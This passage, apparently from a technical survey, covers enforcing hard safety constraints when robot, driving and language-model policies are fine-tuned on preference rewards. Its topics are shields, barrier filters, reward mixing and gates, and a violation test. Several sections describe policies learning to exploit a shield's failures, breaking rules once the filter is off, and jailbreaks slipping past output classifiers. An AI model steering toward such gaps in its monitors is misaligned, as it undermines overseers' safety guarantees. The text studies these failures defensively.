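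When outcomes depend on chance, the shield calculates each action's risk, which Pranger and Könighofer define as the probability of a violation if the robot takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, but if every action exceeds it, the shield permits the least risky one. Unlike the SQRL critic's estimate, this risk does not depend on how the current policy behaves. Small permitted risks still add up over an episode, so a hard constraint requires a threshold of zero and at least one zero-risk action at every step.

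### Why the guarantee survives a new reward

The system starts in the winning region, where every state has at least one action that the shield permits. Every permitted action leads to another state in the region, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. The system therefore never leaves the region and never breaks the rule.

This argument doesn't depend on the reward or on how the policy chooses actions. After fine-tuning with a β of 0.1, the delivery robot tries to speed in 96% of episodes, and a correct shield stops it every time. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Follow the STARs* that engineers who shield a finished policy often need to recompute the shield only when the environment or the specification changes. A new reward changes neither. A cap on KL divergence also holds for any reward, but it still allows the robot to speed more often than it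 did before fine-tuning.

The reward does affect how often a flawed shield lets violations through. Suppose the shield misses 1 in 100 attempts to speed, perhaps because a camera fails to detect a person. The first-stage policy attempts to speed in 1 of 1,000 episodes, so 1 episode in 100,000 contains a violation. After fine-tuning, the policy attempts it in almost every episode, so almost 1 in 100 contains a violation, about ten times the limit. If the shield is already running during fine-tuning, speeding earns the extra preference reward only in situations where the shield fails, so training can steer the policy towards them.

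### What the proof assumes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves that a shield for a rule that only forbids things does not need exact probabilities, as long as its model includes every change of state that can happen. The shield becomes more cautious if the model also includes impossible changes, but it can be unsafe if a possible one is missing. For example, if the delivery robot's model assumes that people approach at no more than 1.5 metres per second, the proof does not apply when someone runs towards the robot.

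If a new reward sends the robot through the loading bay, the shield's model may not include the forklifts there. Pranger and Könighofer's software connects shields to standard reinforcement learning tools and generates models automatically for a set of grid worlds. For other environments, engineers still have to write the model, which can take considerable effort and expertise.

**Adequate sensing.** The shield needs sensor data that identifies the robot's current state in the model. When the state is uncertain, Carr and colleagues track every state that fits the observations so far and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. This can be restrictive. If the delivery robot's sensors reach only 6 metres ahead, it has to stay below about 1.7 metres per second wherever a person could be just out of view. If someone could step out of a doorway right beside it, it has to stay below 1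 metre per second.

A shield can guarantee a rule only if the robot always has an action available that keeps the rule. A robot can always stay under a speed limit if it slows down early enough, but no action can guarantee that it never touches anyone, because a person can walk into it while it is standing still.

A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can also lead the system into a state with no safe way out. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge this limitation of their shield, which calculates risks while the system runs. In a two-player version of the computer game Snake, looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. Because they give no upper limit on the time, they recommend the method only for systems that can wait for an answer. It could suit a delivery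 robot, which can often stop and wait, but not a car on a motorway.

### Filters for continuous movement

A finite game suits decisions such as opening or closing a valve. For continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle, engineers usually use a filter that changes the proposed action as little as possible.

A control barrier function h measures how far the robot is from breaking the rule. It is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, give the general definition. In a simple version, the filter enforces

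rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

so the robot has to approach the boundary more slowly as it gets closer. Let h be the distance to a person minus 0.5 metres, and let α be 1 per second. At 2.5 metres the robot may close the distance at up to 2 metres per second, and at 1 metre at no more than 0.5. The difficulty is finding a suitable h for a complicated robot.

A predictive filter uses a model to simulate the robot's movement over a short horizon. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes a version that looks for a sequence of actions that obeys the constraints throughout, even if the model is wrong by up to a known amount. The sequence must end in a set of states where a backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The filter then applies the first action and repeats the calculation at the next step. It needs more computing power at run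 time than most other filters, but less preparation.

A safety layer is simpler. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, train a neural network on random actions to predict how an action a will change a measured quantity c over one step:

c(next) ≈ c(now) + g · a.

Here g is the network's output for the current state. If the prediction exceeds the limit C, the layer subtracts

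g × (c(now) + g · a − C) / (g · g)

from the action. Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 0.9 metres per second with a limit of 1, and the policy proposes to add 0.3. If g is 1, the prediction is 1.2, so the layer subtracts 0.2 and the robot speeds up by only 0.1.

This formula assumes that only one constraint limits the robot at a time. Dalal and colleagues also rely on a safety margin to allow for inertia. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues object that a safety layer protects only the next step. If the delivery robot is still travelling at 2 metres per second when a person comes within 2 metres, it cannot slow to below the limit in a single step.

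### What happens without the shield

Engineers may hope that a policy will learn safe behavior from its shield, so that they can eventually remove the shield. Könighofer and colleagues tested this in Snake with a reward that encouraged the agent to take risks by cutting off its opponent. Some shields only blocked actions whose collision risk was too high. Others, which they call informed shields, also penalized the agent 100 points for each blocked action. After training, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

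| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, no agent lost through a collision. With it off, the policies trained under a shield did worse and collided more often than the policy trained without one, because the shield had given them less opportunity to learn to avoid collisions. The penalties helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked action may be several steps away from the collision it could cause, which makes the danger harder to learn.

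Carr and colleagues got a different result in six small navigation and search tasks where the agent could not see the full state. Training lasted 5,000 episodes. In two conditions, they removed the shield after the first 1,000 episodes, either at once or by applying it less and less often. The table shows the average number of violations per task.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
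|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

In these tasks, early shielding made the later policy safer. Rewards were rare, and an agent without a shield often failed to learn the task at all. The shield kept the agent alive long enough to find the goal. But the agent also kept learning after the shield was removed, and in several tasks it lost up to 1,000 points for a violation. Even in these favourable conditions, gradual removal did not eliminate violations. It may work much less well during preference fine-tuning, because a preference reward may contain no penalty for violations.

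Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the permitted area. Following the path exactly meant leaving this area, so the reward conflicted with the constraint, as the delivery robot's preference reward does. They trained some policies with a predictive filter, which corrected the drone's actions and kept training from starting in unsafe states. These policies received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. The maximum return was 250.

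| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

In the final tests, no policy broke a constraint with the filter on, and every policy did without it. Larger penalties reduced the number of violations but never to zero. Return is a poor guide to safety, since the fourth policy earned the same return with and without the filter but broke constraints when it was off.

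The few violations during filtered training happened because the researchers had softened the constraints so that the filter could always find a solution. For tests on a real drone, they assumed a maximum model error of 0.052 and treated larger measured errors, which reached 0.127, as outliers. Both choices make the filter practical but weaken the formal guarantee.

### Which action gets the credit

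When a shield replaces an action, the training record can contain the action the policy proposed, the one the robot carried out, or both. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to treat the proposed action in training. One is to penalize it, which discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that they disappear. The other is to give it the reward that the replacement earned. The best policy can then include unsafe proposals, since the shield always replaces them with safe actions. The shield has to stay on in either case.

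The delivery robot shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the shield blocks every attempt to speed and β is again 0.1. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives these results:

| Reward for a blocked attempt to speed | Advantage over complying | Episodes with an attempt after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reward for speeding | 1 | 96% |
| Preference reward for what the robot did | 0 | 0.1% |
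| The same, minus a penalty of 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.01% |

The first row could result from the simple mistake of giving the reward model the policy's commands instead of the robot's movements. In the second row, speeding no longer increases the reward, but without a KL penalty, ordinary drift could still make attempts to speed more common.

The training algorithm limits which action can be stored. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's own actions, have to store the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one. Algorithms that can learn from other policies' data may store the executed action instead, treating the filter as an expert to learn from.

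Engineers also have to decide whether to attach preference labels to the actions the robot proposed or the ones it executed. Raters who watch shielded episodes see a robot that obeys the speed limit, so they can't mark it down for trying to speed. If engineers use the proposed actions, the reward model may learn to reward attempts to speed because raters liked a delivery made at a legal speed. If they use the executed actions, the data contain no speeding, and the reward model has to extrapolate how raters would judge it.

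The corrections can also influence the raters. A policy that repeatedly proposes actions its filter overrides can make a drone move jerkily, an effect known as chattering. Raters may reject such an episode because it looks rough. If engineers apply direct preference optimisation to the executed actions, the policy becomes less likely to choose the safe replacements in that episode. Recording both the proposed and executed actions, and marking each intervention, would let engineers leave the corrected steps out of training or penalise the proposals separately. The three experiments on removing shields all used engineered rewards, so they do not test any of this.

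### A quadruped whose filter learns from preferences

Cosner and colleagues use preferences to tune the filter instead of the policy. Their four-legged robot has a barrier-function filter with parameters that allow for measurement errors and disturbances. Setting every parameter for the worst case makes the robot extremely cautious, so engineers usually give up part of the theoretical guarantee and tune the parameters by hand.

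In the study, a person watched the robot with several settings, compared its performance and labelled each setting as safe or unsafe. A statistical model estimated how much the person would like each untested setting and how uncertain that estimate was. The next settings to try then came only from those that satisfied

estimated score + λ × uncertainty > threshold for safe.

A high λ allows settings where the model's predictions are uncertain. In a simulated test, lower values led to fewer unsafe trials and slowed learning only slightly. The researchers used the method on the robot in simulation, in a laboratory and outdoors.

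The filter stays on throughout, so raters can reduce its safety margins but cannot switch it off. The method avoids settings labelled unsafe but does not rule them out. Cosner and colleagues justify this by treating such settings as undesirable rather than catastrophic, but a hard constraint would have to rule them out.

A stricter version would let raters choose only among settings that engineers had already verified. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolbox for this kind of learning that gives every parameter an upper and a lower bound, which engineers could use to limit raters to verified settings. For the delivery robot, raters could decide how early it slows down for people, as long as every option keeps it below the speed limit. The toolbox also treats labels as noisier than comparisons, which is another reason not to let a hard constraint depend on raters' safety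 labels.

### Safeguards and fallback controllers in driving

On a road, there may be no safe action. In *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) built a safeguard that estimates the current driving policy's risk by simulating it about 9 seconds ahead, along with alternatives such as braking or changing lanes. The safeguard takes over when an alternative looks sufficiently safer. They compared it with standard safeguards that assume the worst about other drivers. Each combination of driving policy and safeguard drove 15,000 simulated rounds of up to 30 seconds in deliberately aggressive traffic.

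| Driving policy | Emergency moves | Collisions, standard | Collisions, adaptive | Interventions per 1,000 km, standard | Interventions per 1,000 km, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | Braking | 61 | 54 | 92.6 | 58.3 |
| Stays in lane | Braking, lane changes | 66 | 43 | 96.3 | 51.0 |
| Changes lanes | Braking, lane changes | 106 | 78 | 167.7 | 80.5 |

The adaptive safeguard intervened much less often and had fewer collisions (54 versus 61), although that difference could easily be due to chance. Its best result still included 43 collisions. Other cars sometimes cut in and then braked hard, and nearby traffic could leave no way to escape. The test also assumed that the car could detect every vehicle within 100 metres, with some noise.

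The study tested two hand-written driving policies with the same safeguard. The policy that changed lanes had 78 collisions, and the one that stayed in its lane had 43. After the results were adjusted to match ordinary traffic, the order reversed, with 1.4 collisions per million kilometres for the lane-changing policy and 2.4 for the other. With an imperfect safeguard, the collision rate therefore also depends on the policy and the traffic. If engineers fine-tune a driving policy on a preference reward, they have to test it again together with its safeguard.

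Another option is to use a conventional controller as a fallback during training. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) presents one such method, called physics-enhanced reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person can take over from the car during training, and the system chooses between the person's action and that of a controller based on a traffic-flow model. The method is meant to produce a policy that performs at least as well as the controller, even when the person gives poor guidance. The feedback consists of interventions and demonstrations, not comparisons, so the method does not produce a preference reward as defined here. Its guarantee is also only as good as the controller, and Cao and colleagues' driving policies, which were conventional traffic models too, crashed in aggressive traffic even with a safeguard.

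### Output classifiers for language models

Developers of language models use a similar arrangement, in which a separate classifier checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks the answer if it looks harmful. Like a post-shield, the classifier works outside the policy and does not depend on the reward used to train the policy. It has an advantage over a car's safeguard because a chatbot can always refuse to answer.

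The classifier lacks a formal model. Whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning, who reads it and what they do with it, and nobody can write this down as a finite set of states with known transitions. Without such a model, developers cannot calculate a winning region or prove a safety guarantee. The classifier learns from examples instead, so they can only measure how often it is wrong.

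Anthropic published such measurements in 2025 for its Constitutional Classifiers, which it tested with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an automated test with 10,000 prompts designed to get past the model's safeguards, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

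The 4.4% applies to deliberate attacks, so it doesn't give the rate of harmful answers in ordinary use. A filter with that failure rate is still far from a hard constraint, and the model's own behaviour still matters. If a classifier misses 4.4% of harmful answers and the model gives one in response to 1% of harmful requests, about 1 harmful request in 2,300 gets a harmful answer. If preference fine-tuning raises the model's rate to 10%, the figure becomes 1 in 230. This assumes the model and the classifier fail independently. If the same requests tend to mislead both, more harmful answers will get through.

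## Mixing the engineered reward with the preference reward

Engineers don't have to discard the engineered reward when they introduce a preference reward. They can train on both, most simply as a weighted sum:

r_mix = r_pref + w × r_eng.

The weight w stays fixed during training, unlike a Lagrange multiplier. De Heuvel and colleagues used a sum of this kind with weights of 0.06 and 0.94, which correspond to a w of about 16. A route with a collision would therefore need a preference score almost 19 units higher to offset the collision penalty. Whether 19 units is a lot depends on the scale of the preference scores.

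### The weight that the delivery robot needs

Let the engineered reward be −1 for a speeding episode and 0 for a compliant one, and let g be the gap by which the preference reward scores speeding higher. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of speeding by exp((g − w)/β). To multiply the odds by a chosen factor f, engineers need

w = g − β ln f.

When the preference reward scores speeding 1 unit higher than not speeding and β is 0.1, a weight of 1.23 holds speeding to 0.01% of episodes, as does a Lagrange multiplier of the same size. If a new preference reward scores speeding 2 units higher, the old weight leaves speeding with a net reward of 0.77, and the robot speeds in 69% of episodes. A multiplier would instead rise until the average met the budget again.

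| Weight w | Speeding with a gap of 1 | With a gap of 1.5 | With a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 13% | 96% |
| 1.23 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 2 | under 0.00001% | 0.0007% | 0.1% |

At this β, each 0.23 of error in the estimated gap changes the odds tenfold, whereas at a β of 1 that would take an error of 2.3.

### What can upset a fixed weight

A gap can double without a dramatic change in raters' opinions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it doubles if raters pick the speeding episode 88 times in 100 instead of 73. Engineers often refit the preference reward during fine-tuning, because the old comparisons cover only the old policy's behaviour, and each refit can change the gap. Rescaling can change it too. If engineers divide the scores by their standard deviation and the episodes become more alike during training, the standard deviation falls and every gap grows, even though raters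 still make the same choices.

A refit can also shift every step's score by the same amount. This does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length, but it matters if a crash ends the episode. If each step now scores 0.01 lower, a crash halfway through a 500-step episode avoids losing 2.5 points over the remaining 250 steps, which is about twice a collision penalty of 1.23.

Preference scores also have no upper limit, so a speeding episode may score high enough to outweigh any fixed penalty. Engineers can clip each episode's total score to between −1 and 1. A weight of 2 then guarantees that the best policy speeds no more often than the first-stage policy. Clipping each step's score to the same range would require a weight of 1,000, because totals over 500 steps can differ by that much.

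A very large weight has its own cost because real actions carry small risks. Suppose raters value overtaking a slow trolley at 0.5 units, and overtaking has a 1% chance of causing a speeding violation. With a weight of 2, the expected penalty is 0.02 and the robot overtakes. With a weight of 100, the expected penalty is 1 and the robot stays behind the trolley. (A safety layer avoids this choice because it corrects the action and has no such weight.)

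### Adding and gating

A gate multiplies the preference score by a safety score s, which is 1 for a safe episode and 0 for an unsafe one. An unsafe episode, such as one with speeding, therefore gets zero reward however much the raters like it.

But multiplication makes the zero point of the preference score important, and comparisons do not determine it. Each row below fits the delivery robot's raters equally well:

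| Preference score, compliant | Preference score, speeding | After the gate, compliant | After the gate, speeding | Episodes with speeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | under 0.00001% |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 96% |

In the first row, the gate removes the reward for speeding but adds no deterrent. In the last row, a compliant episode scores below zero, so the robot gains by breaking the rule. Engineers who use a gate therefore need positive preference scores. Even then, the deterrent is only as large as the score of the safe alternative. If a compliant episode scores 0.1, the speeding rate falls only to 0.04%. A gate on the whole episode also stops deterring the robot after its first violation, because further violations can't lower its reward.

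The driving benchmark NAVSIM uses gates for two of its rules. Its score for a planned path is

collision × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12,

where each term runs from 0 to 1 and a higher value is better. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane. One path drives around it over the pavement, with full marks for everything except the drivable area, and scores 0. Another path waits, makes no progress and scores 7/12, or 0.58. If the benchmark instead subtracted 0.3 for leaving the drivable area, the path over the pavement would score 0.7 and win.

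The formula does not use time to collision as a gate, so a path that makes full progress but passes dangerously close to another car scores 0.58, the same as one that waits.

In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) prefer a product to a sum for their planner, EMPlan, because good progress can compensate for a collision in a weighted sum. They add the logarithms of the scores, which is equivalent to multiplying the scores, so a collision score near zero pulls down the total even if the other scores are high. But their weights weaken the effect of the safety scores. A weight of 0.5 on a logarithm is the same as taking the square root of the score, so a path with a predicted collision score of 0.5 keeps 71% of its value. If we ignore the small term for similarity to human driving, such a path with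 otherwise perfect scores would narrowly beat a safe path that scores 0.7 on the rest. Under NAVSIM's own formula, the risky path would score 0.5 and lose to the safe path's 0.7.

### Learning a correction to the engineered reward

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep the engineered reward unchanged and learn a correction from comparisons. The total reward is

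r_total = r_eng + correction,

where the correction depends on the state, the action and the engineered reward itself. The difference from ordinary mixing is in what the comparisons train. In ordinary mixing, engineers fit the preference reward on its own and then add the penalty. Here they fit the total, so the correction becomes whatever makes the total agree with the raters.

The correction can therefore cancel a penalty. If the delivery robot's raters pick the speeding episode 73 times in 100, its total reward has to be 1 unit higher than the other episode's. With an engineered penalty of 1.23, the learned correction adds 2.23, and a larger penalty leads to a larger correction. With the 1.23 penalty and a β of 0.1, the robot speeds in 96% of episodes, as if there were no penalty.

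Cao and colleagues limit the correction to between −1 and 1 per step. The correction can change the difference between two steps by at most 2, so it cannot fully cancel a penalty of 5 at the step where the violation happens. But it can raise the scores of the other steps in the same episode, and over 500 steps these increases can add up to far more than 5. The method also divides the engineered reward by its standard deviation whenever that exceeds 1. If large progress terms produce a standard deviation of 50, a collision penalty of 50 shrinks to 1, which the correction can offset almost completely at the step where the collision happens.

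In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of an engineered reward for pressing a button, so that it favoured moving away from the goal. A policy trained on the reversed reward alone learned nothing useful, but with the correction it reached a 100% success rate. On a door-unlocking task, the method also overcame a reversed reward, though it learned more slowly than a method that used only preferences. These results show robustness to a bad engineered reward, as the researchers say, but the same flexibility would let the correction reverse a good penalty if the raters' choices favoured the penalised behaviour.

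When the comparisons contain no violations, the method should protect safety better than a preference reward alone, because fitting the data doesn't require cancelling the penalty. A neural network may still extrapolate badly, though.

Keeping the engineered reward helped the robots learn. With 10% of the preference labels wrong, the button-pressing policy succeeded in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 16.0% for a method without an engineered reward. On a real arm picking up a cube and carrying it to a target, the success rates after 800,000 steps of simulated training were 95% and 0%. However, these policies were trained from scratch on the combined reward, so they had no safe behavior from a first stage to lose, and the researchers measured success and reward but not safety violations.

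*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also adds a learned correction, but its training loss favours correcting only events that the engineered reward wrongly scores highly. Such a correction could add a missing penalty, such as one for squeezing past people on a landing, and would be less likely to remove an existing one. The loss discourages removing penalties but doesn't rule it out, so engineers who need a firm guarantee could prevent the correction from raising the reward of any event on a list of violations.

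### Several preference scores for a walking robot

In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) drop the engineered reward and mix several preference scores instead. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a commanded speed over flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. A language model compared pairs of runs separately for speed tracking, stability and smoothness, and they trained a scoring model with one output for each. They weighted the scores 1.5, 1 and 0.1 respectively, but raised the smoothness weight to 0.25 on stairs and obstacles to discourage stumbling.

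Asking the language model about each quality separately gave more accurate comparisons than asking for a single overall judgement. The overall judgements agreed with an expert's hand-written reward on 63% of pairs, while the separate ones agreed with the corresponding parts of that reward on 88% of pairs for speed, 98% for smoothness and 76% for stability. Stability is the closest of the three to a safety rule, and its labels were the least accurate.

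The researchers instructed the language model to rank a run much lower for stability if body height changed a lot, regardless of other factors. This priority applies only to the stability ranking, so good speed tracking can still outweigh poor stability once the researchers add the scores together.

The resulting policies tracked the commanded speed as well as or better than policies trained on the expert's reward, and on flat ground they kept the robot's body closer to level. But the expert's reward also subtracted 1 when a thigh or calf hit something and 10 when a joint exceeded its limit. The preference reward has no such terms, and the reported measures cover speed and posture but not collisions or joint limits, so they don't show whether these violations became more or less common.

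Engineers could add those two penalties back, but they would need new weights. *MAPL* rewards the change in the combined score from one step to the next. In a long episode with a discount of 0.99, this gives the score about a hundredth of the influence it would have if the robot received the score itself at every step. A penalty balanced against the raw score would therefore be about a hundred times too strong.

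### Rules that choose the preference pairs

Engineers can also put safety rules into the preference data. *DriveDPO* does this with a planner that chooses among 8,192 candidate paths. In the first stage, the planner learns to give each path a probability proportional to

similarity to the human driver's path^0.1 × NAVSIM score.

A path that scores zero for a collision gets a target probability of zero, however human it looks.

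The second stage samples 1,024 paths from the planner and uses the one with the best combined score as the preferred example. The rejected example is the path closest to the human driver's among those with a NAVSIM score below 0.3. DPO then trains the planner to tell a safe path from an unsafe one that resembles the human driver's. The table gives the results on NAVSIM, with every term out of 100.

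| Training | Collision term | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Rule score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

The planner trained only on the rules collided more often than the one trained only on human driving, apparently because it drove more aggressively. The planner trained on both matched or beat each of them on the collision and drivable-area terms. Learning from humans can therefore make a planner more cautious than the written rules alone would.

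The DPO stage then improved both gated terms. A collision term of 98.5 still means an at-fault collision in at least 1.5% of the test samples, down from at least 2.1%. The samples, about 12,000 in total, come from only 136 scenes, so the improvement is less certain than it would be with 12,000 independent samples. The choice of rejected examples also mattered. Rejecting the path with the lowest combined score gave a final NAVSIM score of 89.3. EMPlan's second stage, which also uses rule scores to sort good paths from bad ones, raised its score from 88.3 to 89.6.

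In *DriveDPO*, the rules supplied the safety judgements, and no person compared any paths. The second stage also kept the first-stage loss and a KL penalty. The experiment shows that a preference stage can strengthen a written rule when its data follow that rule, but it does not test preferences that conflict with the rule or don't take it into account. In NAVSIM, other road users do not react to the car. In an interactive simulator, the final planner completed 30.6% of routes, but the paper gives no figure there for the planner before DPO.

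### A safety threshold that depends on the instruction

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let passengers influence the safety rule itself. They first trained a driving model by imitation, then fine-tuned it on a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort rewards. The weights depend on instructions such as "I'm in a rush". The safety term is 1 if the time to collision exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and an aggressive instruction lowers the threshold. A language model proposes the weights and thresholds, and experts review them.

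A version trained for comparison used fixed weights of 0.35 for safety, 0.35 for efficiency and 0.30 for comfort. With these weights, a car that drives smoothly at the preferred speed but too close to others scores 0.65. A car that keeps a safe gap but drives far from the preferred speed also scores about 0.65. In the full method, an aggressive instruction raises the weight on efficiency, which can give the unsafe car the higher score.

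With the full method, the car completed 67.4% of test routes under aggressive instructions and 71.6% under conservative ones. With fixed weights, where only the thresholds for time to collision and comfort changed, it completed 71.0% and 71.1%. This suggests that changing the weights did more harm than changing the thresholds. But the benchmark has only 220 routes, so the gap between aggressive and conservative instructions under the full method is about nine routes, which could be chance. Before fine-tuning, the model completed about 66% of routes under either instruction.

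More worryingly, adding an aggressive instruction to the profile of an already fast driver cut the driving score in emergency braking from 95.1 to 84.0, while the other three profiles lost 2 points or less. Each score comes from only three routes. Wang and colleagues do not report collisions separately, so it is unclear how much safety declined, if at all.

Neither version used a reward fitted to comparisons, but engineers who combine rules with preferences must also decide what a preference may change. The researchers describe upper limits on the weights and thresholds for each style. A hard constraint on time to collision would need a lower limit that no instruction can override.

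### Rule-based rewards for language models

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI added written rules to a preference reward. They split a safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as whether it refuses, sounds judgemental or complies with the request. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

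R_total = R_pref + Σ wᵢ × φᵢ,

where the φᵢ are these probabilities and some combinations of them, and R_pref comes from comparisons of helpfulness alone.

The method fits the weights to the particular preference reward in use. For each of about 6,700 prompts, the researchers generated four answers of known quality, from an ideal one to an unacceptable one. They then chose weights that minimise

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)),

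averaged over the pairs. This loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Applied to the delivery robot, with its preference gap of 1, it would require a penalty of 2, and if a refit raised the gap to 2, it would require a penalty of 3. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, so engineers can repeat it whenever they change the preference reward. It fixes the ranking only for the generated answers, however, and training may lead the policy to answers unlike any of them.

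The table compares three large models after reinforcement learning. The first two columns show human evaluators' judgments, and the last shows an automated measurement on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations.

| Reward | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | Answers without unsafe content, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
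| With human safety preferences | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The rules greatly reduced unsafe answers with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. The human safety data made the model even safer, but that model refused about 15% of the harmless requests. The model with rule-based rewards still gave unsafe content on 4% of the unsafe prompts, which is too often for a hard constraint.

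A smaller comparison comes closer to the case where a safety reward is dropped between training stages. The researchers first trained a model on examples of ideal safe answers, then used only the helpfulness reward in reinforcement learning. The model was moderately safer than one not trained on those examples, but less safe than one that also had the rule-based reward in the second stage. In another run, they skipped the safe examples and used the rule-based reward only in the second stage. That model did well on safety but refused more harmless requests.

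*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that OpenAI later used to train GPT-5. For safety-related prompts, the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a clearly unsafe answer scores 0 for safety, so it earns nothing. The helpfulness score also gives credit for a well-explained refusal or a safe alternative. Without that credit, a refusal would earn almost as little as a harmful answer, and training would do little to favor the refusal.

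Intermediate safety scores still let a model trade safety for helpfulness. A borderline answer with a safety score of 0.5 and perfect helpfulness earns 0.5, more than a completely safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.4. To prevent this, developers would have to set every safety score below some threshold to zero.

Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one trained with this reward and one trained to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's answers safe and 87% of the second's. The reviewers found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second in 30%. Because the second model was trained to refuse rather than trained on the sum of the two scores, the experiment cannot show whether multiplying the scores works better than adding them.

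## Testing whether the constraint still holds

Every method described so far depends on assumptions that fine-tuning can break, so engineers still need to count violations after the reward changes. The count is hard to interpret unless they also know how often the first-stage policy broke the constraint under the same conditions.

### A before-and-after test

1. Before fine-tuning, choose the test scenarios, define a violation and set the acceptable rate. Keep the scenarios out of the training data.
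2. Run the first-stage policy on them with any shield on. In a simulator, repeat the runs with the shield off.
3. Fine-tune the policy and freeze it.
4. Run the new policy on the same scenarios, with the same starting positions and random seeds and the shield both on and off.
5. Compare the violation rates, and how often each policy completes its task.

The violation count should come from a measurement independent of the training signal, because a test that uses the same learned cost would miss the same violations that were missed during training. For example, an external motion tracker could measure the delivery robot's speed.

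Testing with the shield on measures the risk to people near the robot, while testing with it off measures how much the policy relies on the shield. Policies trained behind a shield often break constraints without it. The shield-off runs can also detect a change sooner. Suppose the shield fails to stop 1 in 100 attempts to speed, and fine-tuning raises attempts from 0.1% to 1% of episodes. With the shield on, 3,000 episodes would probably contain no violations either before or after fine-tuning. With it off, the expected number of violations would rise from 3 to 30.

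GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, designed a similar test for buyers who cannot see how a supplier trained a policy. The buyer supplies the cost function, and an episode fails if the policy doesn't complete its task or if its total cost exceeds a budget, here 100. They ran each policy for 10,000 episodes per setting. One policy for a simulated four-legged robot failed its task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. Another, trained with a Lagrange multiplier and an average cost limit of 25, exceeded 100 in 80% of episodes, so its average cost in the test was more than three times the training limit. The researchers trained only one policy per method, so these results are weak evidence about the methods in general.

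The test should include task completion, as an experiment with a simulated car shows. When GS and colleagues added slight noise to the car's sensor readings, one policy exceeded the safety budget less often, in 14.6% of episodes instead of 19.5%. But it failed its task in 70% of episodes, which it had never done without the noise.

### Why other measurements are poor substitutes

A policy with a higher average reward can violate the constraint more often, as happens with the delivery robot. In one of GS and colleagues' navigation tests, a policy with an average reward of 26.5 failed in 10.9% of episodes, while one with an average reward of 21.7 failed in 3.1%.

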